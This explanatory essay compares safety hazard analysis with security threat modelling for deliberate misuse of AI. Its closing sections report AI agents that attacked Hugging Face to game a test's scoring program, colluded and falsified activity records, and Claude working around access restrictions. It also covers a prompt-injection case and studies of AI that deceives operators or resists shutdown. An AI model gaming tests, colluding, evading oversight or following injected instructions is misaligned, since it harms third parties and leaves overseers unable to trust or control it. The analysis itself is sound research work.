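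Some of the other proposals are measures a security team might also suggest. OpenAI could measure normal usage so that it can spot suspicious volumes, and it could learn more about its customers. In the longer term, it could train classifiers to recognise malicious requests, such as a request for code to break into a database.

OpenAI also carried out a separate security analysis, published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). OpenAI's researchers found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write components for them, and that it was no better than ordinary language models at composing phishing messages. They also considered an attacker who plants examples in the training data so that Codex suggests unsafe code to honest programmers. The published hazard analysis discusses unsafe suggestions mainly as inadvertent. OpenAI therefore benefited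 somewhat from doing both analyses, even though the hazard analysis already included malicious users.

### What a model can know about its user

Khlaaf and colleagues hoped that classifiers would eventually recognise malicious requests. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this can't work for much misuse, because the request contains nothing malicious. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model is never given, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

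Suppose an assistant receives a million requests for ordinary-looking work emails, and 1,000 of them come from fraudsters. If the fraudulent requests look exactly like the honest ones, a filter that blocks half of the fraudulent requests will also block half of the honest ones, so it would refuse 499,500 honest requests to stop 500 fraudulent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in more serious misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs help with growing cells and obtaining materials, and most of their questions would be ordinary biology questions. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times more than false information did.

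Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. They first included sexual images of adults who have not consented, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether someone has consented. Many developers refuse all nude images instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reasonable tradeoff, but refusing all emails would block far more legitimate use.

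In STPA's terms, the model is a controller that has to decide whether to refuse without feedback about what the user will do with the answer. An analyst who drew the control structure could notice the missing feedback and move the decision to a controller that has it. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion without using STPA. They want most defences to be where the harm happens, such as an email scanner that can inspect the attachment.

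They also recommend that the company hosting the model monitor its use. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and may have evidence from a fraud that has already happened. That is much more information than a model has when it answers one request.

Cullen's short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but rejects its general rule. Cullen argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published it, similarly wrote that people can misuse planes and medicines too, yet governments regulate the properties of both very closely. These replies count against the essay's title more than its argument, because Narayanan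 and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is still useful.

Better detection is a stronger challenge. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that check a model's internal activity for misuse while it handles a request. These checks take little computation, and if they find something suspicious, another language model examines it more carefully. Anthropic's system focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did well against expert testers. Google DeepMind's addresses cyberattacks, a harder problem, and known methods of evading safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time.

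These results show that companies can recognise some dangerous requests far more reliably than the essay might suggest. They don't help with the email about the deadline, which may look innocent inside the model as well. AI agents could make such fraud a little easier to recognise, because an agent that writes the email, builds the false login page and collects the passwords has all the context it needs. But a careful fraudster could give each task to a different company's agent.

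Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers will look hard for misuse they can't prevent. A developer whose testers find a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it. If the testers instead build an effective phishing operation out of harmless answers, the developer has to admit that it is selling a useful tool for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing.

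### Where the system ends

If the harm from an email written by a model depends on what happens to it afterwards, an analyst has to decide how much of the outside world to include. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, write that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models usually covers questions that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. They call the first kind of work "downstream" and the second "upstream".

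A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the road layout. An analyst who draws the boundary around the model alone leaves out the victim, the bank and the email scanner, but if she includes everything the model might affect, she can't finish the analysis.

One practical solution is to analyse a particular misuse. For romance fraud, the system might consist of the writing assistant, a dating site, the victim and her bank. The analyst could then look for delays and missing feedback between them, as in the voice-cloning example. But choosing which misuse to analyse requires some knowledge of what criminals are doing. No single company controls the whole system either, so each would have to rely on the others to carry out the analyst's recommendations.

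Lawyers have a similar problem with "misuse", which means little unless a product has an intended use. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. The provider of a general-purpose system can therefore strongly influence what counts as misuse by how it writes these materials.

Users can also change a system's purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot. If an employee does so anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. This puts the duty on the organisation that knows the context, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest. This approach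 works for an employer who wants to obey the law, but a fraudster is unlikely to set up a risk management system.

### Operators who want the harm

The analysis is even harder when the person in charge of the system intends harm. In the control structure for the lender who looks for people unable to repay, the managers are at the top. They tell the data scientists to find such customers, the model finds them, and the sales staff offer them loans. Every command has the effect the managers want, and accurate feedback about missed payments helps them choose the next victims. If a safety engineer reported that this feedback was too slow and the managers sped it up, she would have made the fraud more efficient.

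STPA can deal with this if the analyst adds a level above the managers. Leveson and Thomas count regulators and courts as part of control, so she can include a regulator that can fine the lender or withdraw its licence. She would then ask what the regulator needs to know and whether the managers could falsify it. The lender's own reports would be poor feedback, and complaints from borrowers would be better. But the lender has no reason to commission this analysis, and a regulator that carried it out would know less about the system than the people it was investigating.

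A threat model has the same weakness, since few companies would list themselves as the adversary, but their customers can list them. Qi and colleagues note that companies providing AI services may act as adversaries, because they can read everything on their servers. A law firm that uses a chatbot could include the provider in its threat model and keep clients' secrets out of the conversation.

Rules about foreseeable misuse don't help against the lender either, because he is using the system for what he built it to do. He could also describe a harmless purpose in his documents. The EU AI Act instead prohibits some practices. According to Smuha's summary, these include AI that manipulates people's free will in harmful ways and some methods of classifying people by their behaviour.

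A criminal who runs a downloaded model in secret has no licence that could be revoked and files no documents. This is the closest modern case to what Amodei and colleagues called abuse. Until the police find him, the only remaining controllers are those around the victim, such as her email provider and bank.

### Liability when a user defeats the safeguards

Courts may have to decide whether a company should pay for harm that its customer intended. Under American law, following best practice may protect a company from liability when a user defeats its safeguards. But the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whom Qi and colleagues cite, finds it unclear what would count as reasonable care for the security of AI in operation.

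The product standards could give a court something more specific to examine, such as whether the company had built protection into the service or only forbidden fraud in its terms of use, which would be the last resort under Guide 51. The court could also compare the company with its competitors. If several voice-cloning services already required a live reading, a company that required only a ticked box would have trouble arguing that its safeguards were reasonable.

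If the fraudster asked for a letter and got one, there is no broken safeguard to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make liability simple: a company would pay only if its model failed to meet a guarantee. They admit that without this rule, nobody has a good understanding of how to divide responsibility for misuse. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost because they profit from the good uses, but they see no legal way to enforce it.

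As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also refer to the principle of the least cost avoider, which gives responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When one account requests forty love letters for forty different names, the least cost avoider is probably the company running the assistant, because it can see all forty requests. For a single letter, it is more likely the dating site or the bank, although neither built the model or earned anything from it.

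## What trials of the methods have found

A company that wants to stop fraudsters from using its writing assistant has to choose how to anticipate them. There are reasonable arguments for both hazard analysis and security analysis, so it would help to know which finds more deliberate harm in practice.

In a fair trial, several teams of similar skill would analyse the same system in the same amount of time, each using a randomly assigned method. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used would then assess the findings. The comparisons that include STPA-Sec fall well short of this, mainly because the researchers did the analyses themselves.

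### Three methods on one boat

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods that cover both accidents and attacks. The boat, called Revolt, is a three-metre, 257-kilogram model of a planned ship. It was meant to become autonomous, but at the time an operator still controlled it remotely. Three of the researchers worked at a Norwegian university and the fourth at DNV GL, which had commissioned the boat.

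They began with FMVEA, an extended form of FMEA, then used STPA with STPA-Sec, and finished with CHASSIS, which is built around misuse cases. They found mostly different kinds of hazard with each method.

| Method | Kind of hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | A single component fails or comes under attack | Somebody jams the wireless connection |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Components or people interact unsafely | An operator sets a route and launch position while other ships are leaving and the dock has not given permission |
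| CHASSIS | People or machines do things in the wrong order | The operator skips the safety and security procedures, and delayed feedback makes commands arrive too late |

Torkildson and colleagues concluded that STPA with STPA-Sec and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but they published no counts. They applied FMVEA mainly to one component, the boat's embedded computer, whereas their STPA covered four commands, for position, speed, course and access to the boat's systems. Given this difference in scope, it isn't surprising that they found fewer interactions with FMVEA.

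The order of the analyses is another problem. The researchers had already analysed the boat twice before they started on CHASSIS, so they may have noticed some hazards because they knew the boat better. Separate teams, or a different order for each team, would have dealt with this.

They also found that STPA and CHASSIS could take longer than FMVEA. Drawing the control structure for STPA took 30 hours, compared with 27 for the main FMVEA table. Young and Leveson had reported that STPA seemed to need less time than older hazard analyses. The version of STPA used on the boat may partly explain the disagreement. It requires analysts to work through every combination of the conditions that make a command safe or unsafe, and the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added.

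The trial gives some support to critics who think STPA-Sec neglects confidentiality. Torkildson and colleagues listed loss of information as one of their losses and found some threats that way. But they warned that an analyst could still miss stored data that was poorly encrypted, because no command to the boat depends on it.

They admitted that their list of hazards might be incomplete, but thought other researchers would see the same main differences between the methods. That is plausible for the kinds of hazard found, since each method directs the analyst's attention to something different. It is less plausible that other researchers would also find more hazards with the same method.

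### Whether to start with security

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, analysed the same boat again to see what STPA-Sec had missed. They combined STPA-Sec with five security techniques, one at a time, and counted the new threats.

| Technique added to STPA-Sec | New threats | What they involved |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly unencrypted data passing between components |
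| Misuse cases | 2 | Data flow and encryption in the communication system |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the wireless network |
| Business process diagram | 1 | A malicious operator who records keystrokes to learn the boat's movements and cargo |
| Diagram of social dependencies | 0 | |

The numbers are so small that another team might easily have ranked the techniques differently. The kind of threat is more informative. Most of the new threats concerned data that the analysts had overlooked while concentrating on how people and computers control the boat. The earlier trial had suggested the same weakness.

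The researchers then tested whether the order of the analyses matters. They drew a data-flow diagram and looked for security threats before they looked for unsafe control actions. This revealed four more places where the boat needed encrypted messages, such as the link between its cameras and its controllers. An attacker who tampered with one of these links might cause an unsafe control action. The researchers concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks and recommended a security analysis both before and after the safety analysis.

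The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They compared the new results with their 2018 STPA analysis, which started with safety and did not include this kind of data-flow analysis. The new analysis therefore changed the order and added a technique, and they also knew the boat better by then. To test the order alone, they could have given two new teams the same techniques and told one to start with hazards and the other with attacks.

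Their explanation of the result is still useful. Because they started with the data, they looked beyond the links that control the boat and included a 4G connection that they could easily have overlooked. An analyst could get the same benefit by drawing the data-flow diagram separately instead of copying it from the control structure, whichever analysis she does first.

### Tests by a method's own designers

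Researchers who propose a new method often provide the only test of it. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* compares STPA-Sec with the paper's own version, which replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. The paper applies both to a toy example, a system that lets a driver lock and unlock a car with a smartphone.

The researchers compared the two sets of results and found that the same problem often appeared in both at different levels of detail. With STPA-Sec, they wrote one scenario in which somebody maliciously modifies the phone's software. With their own method, they split this into three: the phone skips the encryption but reports that it has worked, an attacker replaces the encryption key, or an attacker changes the encryption algorithm. They did not report how many problems they found with each method.

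A simple count would give their method three findings and STPA-Sec one, although both cover the same modified software. The count can also be higher for STPA-Sec, because it may list one weakness in how the phone sends data several times, under registering, logging in and unlocking the doors. A trial that counts findings therefore needs a rule for what makes a single finding.

The comparison also weakens the authors' criticism that STPA-Sec gives too little attention to confidentiality. Their own STPA-Sec analysis includes a leak of the user's account name and password, with an eavesdropper as one possible cause. But they had listed leaked information as a vulnerability at the start, and a team that hadn't done so might have missed the leak.

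Span's (2025) Colorado State University dissertation, *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design*, examines why design teams neglect security and proposes a method called EGRESS. Engineers use it to set security goals before choosing a system's architecture. Like STPA, it starts with losses and hazards, but it also includes misuse cases. Span supports the method with two worked examples, one for managing traffic in space and one for off-road navigation, but doesn't compare teams that use it with teams that don't.

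In the navigation example, Span checked the system's critical functions against the list of goals, noticed that no goal covered authenticating outside connections, and added one. This shows that the method can help an engineer correct an omission, but another method might have prevented it.

Span has no data from systems in operation and appeals instead to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. The dissertation concludes that nobody, including expert reviewers, has refuted the claim that early security goals improve design. But Popper's approach requires a test that the claim could fail, and an example worked by the method's designer is hardly such a test. A comparison of design teams with and without EGRESS could have been one, because the claim would have been weakened if both had missed as many threats.

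Young and Leveson announced a much better test of STPA-Sec, a formal comparison with real red teams using traditional techniques such as attack trees. It was due to finish by spring 2014, but no published results have come to light. The 2021 paper on the car key lists earlier uses of STPA-Sec on a gas turbine, a space system, a small drone and mining vehicles, but doesn't mention a comparison with red teams. Research projects fail to produce papers for many reasons, so the planned test isn't evidence for or against STPA-Sec.

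### Experiments with outside participants

In *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, Labunets (2016) avoided some of these problems by having people apply methods they hadn't invented. The participants analysed two realistic systems, an electronic health record service and a network of smart electricity meters, using descriptions that came from companies. Outside experts then rated the threats and safeguards the participants found. But all the methods were security methods, so the experiments can't show whether a hazard analysis would have done better.

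In one experiment, 15 master's students and 25 professionals formed 15 groups and tried five methods. With only about three groups per method, the experiment was too small to show which method led to the best safeguards.

Labunets then compared CORAS, in which analysts draw diagrams of threats, with methods that use tables. When 28 students worked in groups, they found about 50% more threats with the diagrams. When 29 students worked individually, they found about 40% more good-quality threats with the tables, but the difference was not statistically significant.

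In the second experiment, the advantage of diagrams disappeared, perhaps because Labunets used a different table-based method or because the students worked alone. A researcher who had stopped after the first experiment, with groups, could have confidently recommended diagrams. None of the trials of STPA-Sec on the boat or the car key included a repetition by other people, so their results may be just as fragile.

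The students who worked individually still clearly preferred the diagrams. Labunets found no consistent relationship between how useful participants thought a method was and how well they did with it. This matters because many other studies mainly measure whether people can use a method and whether they like it.

In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) gave 102 students a series of tasks with attack-defence trees. Of these, 53 had a strong background in computer science and 49 had very little. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they used the trees or what they thought of them. They also drew trees of similar quality for a scenario of their own choice.

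This is encouraging for a company that wants its managers or fraud investigators to take part in threat modelling. But the students used no other method, so the study can't show whether attack-defence trees reveal more threats than STPA-Sec. An earlier study, *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), also found that users understood and liked the trees, but left comparisons with other techniques to future work.

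Schiele and Gadyatskaya also review some direct comparisons. In one, participants did better with attack trees than with misuse cases, though they liked the two about equally. Repeating the experiment with people from industry gave similar results, which suggests that students can reasonably substitute for professionals in such experiments. On the Norwegian boat, misuse cases added two threats and the attack tree only one. That doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, because the researchers counted only threats that STPA-Sec had missed.

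Another study in the review tested the STRIDE checklist with computer science students. Most of the threats the students identified were correct, but they missed many others. Tests of LINDDUN, a method for finding threats to privacy, had the same result. So a team that checks only whether its findings are correct may greatly overrate its method.

The analysts' experience can also hide the effect of the method. In a pilot study with 36 professionals and 13 students, Labunets found that some groups dropped the method they had been given and used one they already knew. Professionals who recognised a scenario could also reuse safeguards from an earlier job. In later experiments, participants therefore had to explain how the method had led them to their results.

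Labunets also tested catalogues of threats and safeguards with air traffic management professionals. Those who weren't security experts but had a catalogue did almost as well as security experts without one. This supports the work that security engineers put into catalogues such as ATLAS. It also suggests that giving STPA-Sec analysts a catalogue would be an easy way to help those who know little about attacks. But the catalogues came from a mature industry, and a list of known attacks is less helpful for a product that criminals have just begun to misuse.

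### From findings to prevented harm

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind measures what analysts write down, which may have little to do with how much harm they prevent. Suppose criminals steal $1 million a year with the help of a voice-cloning service, $700,000 of it through a bribed employee and the rest in nine other ways. A team that finds only the bribery has identified more than twice as much of the damage as a team that finds the other nine ways, despite having one finding instead of nine.

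Acting on that finding also wouldn't necessarily prevent $700,000 of fraud, because the company might introduce a weak safeguard or the criminals might switch to one of the other nine methods. To measure the harm prevented, researchers would have to follow similar services for long enough to compare their losses. Span makes the same point about security in general, and adds that the threats would keep changing while the researchers collected their data.

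Labunets cites a 2015 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that gives a rough idea of outcomes. It reported that 91% of companies had adopted a risk-based security method, but that average losses from security incidents had fallen by only 5% in a year while security budgets had risen by 24%. Labunets takes this as a reason to doubt whether the methods work. However, attackers may have become more active that year, in which case losses might have been much higher without the methods.

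### Machine learning systems

Evidence from machine learning consists mostly of opinions and single examples. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. The 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning but were not experts in safety engineering.

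The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten minutes discussing it. She explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, and varied their order between interviews. The practitioners liked how both methods would structure their work. They thought FMEA left out how people interact with a system, whereas STPA included this but required more cooperation between teams. One product manager said companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". The practitioners also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it further.

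Practitioners had doubts about using either method on systems with no fixed use, such as large language models and image generators. An FMEA begins with a list of functions, but one researcher pointed out that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries. STPA requires an analyst to decide who controls what, and practitioners found it hard to see where to draw the boundary. These doubts have become more important since 2022, because general-purpose chatbots are now among the most widely used machine learning systems.

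The interviews provide very little evidence about deliberate harm. They covered social and ethical risk in general, and the practitioners didn't have time to give adequate feedback on loss scenarios, the step where STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes.

Researchers have since applied STPA to newer AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers, who could check that the control structure is accurate. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the builders of a hazard analysis tool based on language models used STPA on the tool itself. They found that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. This shows that analysts can use STPA to identify a deliberate attack on a machine learning system. But the builders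 knew their tool very well, and they did not compare their results with those of a separate security method.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that directly compares a hazard analysis with a security analysis on a machine learning system. The boat study is a poor substitute. Torkildson and colleagues thought that none of their three methods would be enough for a boat that learns, because its software would be hard to review and would need continuous checking. The attackers in their study also mostly interfere with the boat's computers and communications, whereas a chatbot's adversary may be a paying customer who uses it exactly as its makers intended.

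A chatbot developer could run a more useful trial with its own records. It could give several teams a description of an older model as it was at release, ask half to use STPA-Sec and half to build a threat model, and compare their predictions with the misuse its investigators later found. This would favour the method that anticipated real fraud over the one that produced the longest list, though it would leave out any misuse the investigators had missed. The hardest part might be finding analysts who hadn't already read about the frauds.

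## Whether intent matters, and whose intent it is

The safeguards a company should choose may depend on why somebody would cause the harm. Young and Leveson doubt that intent matters much if the design prevents the loss, and they point out that investigators may never learn whether a loss was deliberate.

One way to test their claim is to change the motive and see which safeguards still work.

### Safeguards that depend on the motive

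Suppose a small company lets an AI agent pay its bills, up to a limit of $500 a day. The limit stops the payment if the agent misreads a $400 invoice as $4,000, or if a dishonest bookkeeper tells the agent to send $4,000 to his cousin. The company doesn't have to know whether the cause is error or fraud. Other safeguards do little or nothing unless someone is trying to take the money.

| Safeguard | Against an honest mistake | Against a dishonest bookkeeper |
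|---|---|---|
| Daily spending limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| One-day delay, so that the owner can cancel | Works if the owner checks | Works if the owner checks, but he can choose a day when she won't |
| Threat of prosecution | Makes people a little more careful at best | Works if he expects to get caught |
| Ban on the person responsible | Removes somebody who may never repeat the mistake | Works until he finds an accomplice |
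| Keeping the limit secret | No effect | He has to risk discovery to find out what it is |
| Report to the police | There is no crime to investigate | May recover the money |
| Forecast from past incidents | Fairly reliable while the work stays the same | Unreliable once the company blocks his usual method |

Young and Leveson are right about the first two safeguards, with one qualification. A limit of $500 per payment would also have stopped the misread invoice, but the bookkeeper could have ordered ten payments of $490 and taken $4,900. So the company can choose a spending limit without knowing the motive, but to set it properly, it has to imagine someone trying to get round it.

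The other safeguards matter most when the design can't prevent the loss. The company can't delay every payment, because some suppliers want their money at once. For those payments, it has to rely partly on the bookkeeper's fear of prison, which doesn't stop him from misreading an invoice. Mistaking the motive can also do damage. If the company dismisses an honest bookkeeper over a slip, his colleagues may start hiding their own slips, and the owner will lose feedback she needs.

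### People who intend only part of what they do

Definitions based on intent work best when somebody either means the harm or has no idea that it could happen. Many people fall in between. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, just to see whether it will answer, intends to defeat the refusal but not to build a bomb. He has attacked the chatbot by making it do what its operator forbids, but he hasn't misused it. If he posts the prompt that worked, people with worse plans can copy it. The developer should repair the refusal whatever the person's motive, but the motive matters a lot when deciding whether to call the police.

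Insiders who break rules to save time are another awkward case. A railway worker who is tired of false alarms might tape over a door sensor so that the trains leave on time. He broke the rule on purpose, but he didn't want the doors to hurt anyone. His motive helps identify the best remedy, because a sensor with fewer false alarms would give him no reason to use the tape, though it would make no difference to a saboteur.

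In a prompt injection attack, the parties involved can have different intentions. An honest user asks an agent to summarise her unread email. One message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward her bank statements to him, and the agent obeys. The user wanted a summary, the stranger wanted the statements, and the agent followed instructions, as its developer had trained it to do. Whether the harm was intentional depends on whose intent counts. Lin and colleagues would reasonably treat it as a security problem because of the stranger's intent.

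An analyst using STPA could describe what the stranger did without mentioning his motive. In her control structure, commands come from the user, and the email is only information for the agent to read. By putting a command in the email, the stranger becomes a controller that her control structure leaves out. She could find this weakness by asking, for every input, whether the agent might treat it as a command.

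Asking the same question would also reveal an accident. Suppose a colleague forwards a message she wrote for somebody else, which says "delete the old customer files", and the agent deletes them. Both cases would be less dangerous if the agent needed the user's approval before sending or deleting anything. But if the agent ignores the stranger's message, he will probably reword it, which the colleague won't do, and he may also try to make the request look like something the user would approve.

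The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from published lists, avoids some of this confusion by coding the actor and the intent separately. The actor can be a human, an AI system or something else. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The first version, from 2024, classes 35% of its 777 risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional. For most of the others, the original list didn't make the intent clear. The repository attributes 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans.

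The database has grown since then, so these shares may have changed. They also reflect how often people write about each kind of risk, which may differ greatly from how often each kind of harm happens. Still, the nearly equal numbers of intentional and unintentional risks suggest that a developer who planned for only one kind would ignore a large part of the literature. The coding is less useful for prompt injection, where a coder could defensibly name either the stranger or the agent as the actor.

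Under the repository's definition, an actor causes harm intentionally if it expects the harm and goes ahead, even if it doesn't want the harm and is acting for some other reason. The actor can be an AI system.

### Harm that no person wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform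 for sharing AI models.

No person had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, which OpenAI had apparently never set it up to do. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

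The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would help the whole group, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

Agents also falsified about 7% of the roughly 1,300 activity records that the investigators examined, though only in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were instead trying to fool the scoring program.

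Whether the event was an attack or a control failure depends partly on whose system the analyst is studying. For Hugging Face, it was plainly an attack, because intruders kept trying new ways into its systems. The company would have needed much the same defences against human intruders. For OpenAI, the event was closer to a loss of control over its own test.

A hazard analyst at OpenAI might have started with the hazard that agents in a test act on another organisation's systems, then asked who could stop them and how that person would know to do so. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. The analyst could have looked for this missing feedback without any theory about what agents want.

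A security analyst would have asked what the agents might want and what they could access. If she had taken seriously that an agent might attack a company for a test score, she would have examined everything the agents shared, in case they could use it to cooperate. But she might easily have misjudged their motives. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the obvious assumption would have been that each agent wanted to pass its own.

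The two published investigations divided the subject similarly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an effort to understand why the safeguards failed. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are much milder. For example, Anthropic's model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

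*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case involving the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had assigned the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them.

This looks most like an accident, since the assignment made it likely. A hazard analyst who considered the command "submit this form" would ask what happens if a real organisation receives the form. A security analyst at Anthropic could easily miss the problem, because no adversary was involved and nothing of Anthropic's was at risk. An analyst working for the police would probably have a safeguard already, because any public tip line attracts false tips from people.

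The cases in which Claude worked around a restriction are harder to classify. Like the railway worker with his tape, the model got past a barrier to finish a job, and neither "fault" nor "attack" fully describes that. In September, Anthropic described some earlier and more serious incidents as partly "recklessness", which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The word fits because a reckless driver doesn't want to hit anybody, but few people would call it a pure accident if he did.

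The other problem Anthropic identified in those incidents was biased reasoning. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet. In STPA's terms, it had a false process model, much like the controller in the Stuxnet example, but Claude had correct feedback available. Better feedback alone might not be enough if the controller disregards or misinterprets it.

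Anthropic's response largely followed the order that Young and Leveson recommend. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it doesn't regard the incidents as purely operational problems, but that it dealt with containment and monitoring first. It had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

### Two STPA studies of AI systems that may resist

Researchers had tried to analyse such systems with STPA before these incidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes a simple arrangement in which a human operator controls a process that includes an AI system. It goes round the control loop and lists ways the AI could cause the operator to lose control.

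In one scenario, the AI has different goals from those its designers intended, and it obeys commands, such as an order to shut down, only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Barrett and colleagues classify the cause as a flaw in the operator's process model, since she wrongly believes that the AI has the intended goals. This neatly fits a hostile purpose into STPA without changing the method, but, as with Charlie's attack on Bob, naming the mistake doesn't help the operator discover it. In a related scenario, the AI recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only during the test, so the feedback the operator receives confirms her false belief.

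Another of their scenarios gives a good reason to ask about motives. The AI refuses a command because it realises that obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. The operator sees only that it has disobeyed, and she needs to know why before she can decide whether to override it.

Barrett and colleagues think STPA is promising partly because it already covers organisations, in which a chief executive has to control thousands of people who may deceive him. They acknowledge that an AI may deceive people much faster and on a larger scale. Their study excludes malevolent people and AI agents that work together, so it would not have covered the most important feature of the July attack. They also leave open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than its operators. They suggest that if no control structure could work, the analysis might at least show designers that they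 shouldn't build the system.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstruct from public documents. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities. One unsafe control action is that the company's safety staff stop the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The reason could be a slow decision procedure or a delayed warning.

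These findings hold whatever the agent is trying to do, and so does another finding, that the published safety policies name someone who can allow a model's temporary internal use before a full audit but nobody who can pause or restrict it. A company could fix this without deciding whether its models have motives. Motive would still affect how bad a delay is, because an agent that wanted to avoid being stopped could act when the safety staff were slowest.

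Carlucci and colleagues also use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. For example, several teams may each have a sensible reason to relax a different safeguard, which leaves all the safeguards weaker at once. Carlucci and colleagues warn that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to defeat the safeguards would violate this assumption. Motive therefore matters more to some forms of hazard analysis than Young and Leveson's argument might suggest.

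They used language models to draft candidate loss scenarios and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. That would be more serious for a team that suspected its models of hiding something.

### Whether to treat the agent as an adversary

Supporters of the control view can cite the July attack as evidence. No person wanted it, so a threat model that listed only people would have missed it. The motive was also hard to establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring. METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Stronger containment would have protected Hugging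 Face whichever of the two motives was correct, and OpenAI could have built it without knowing which one was.

Security specialists can draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. The agents looked for new methods when one failed, shared what they learned and tampered with evidence. If OpenAI had calculated the strength of its safeguards by treating each agent as a separate source of random mistakes, the result would have been far too optimistic. A team that expected only mistakes would also have had little reason to protect activity records from the agents.

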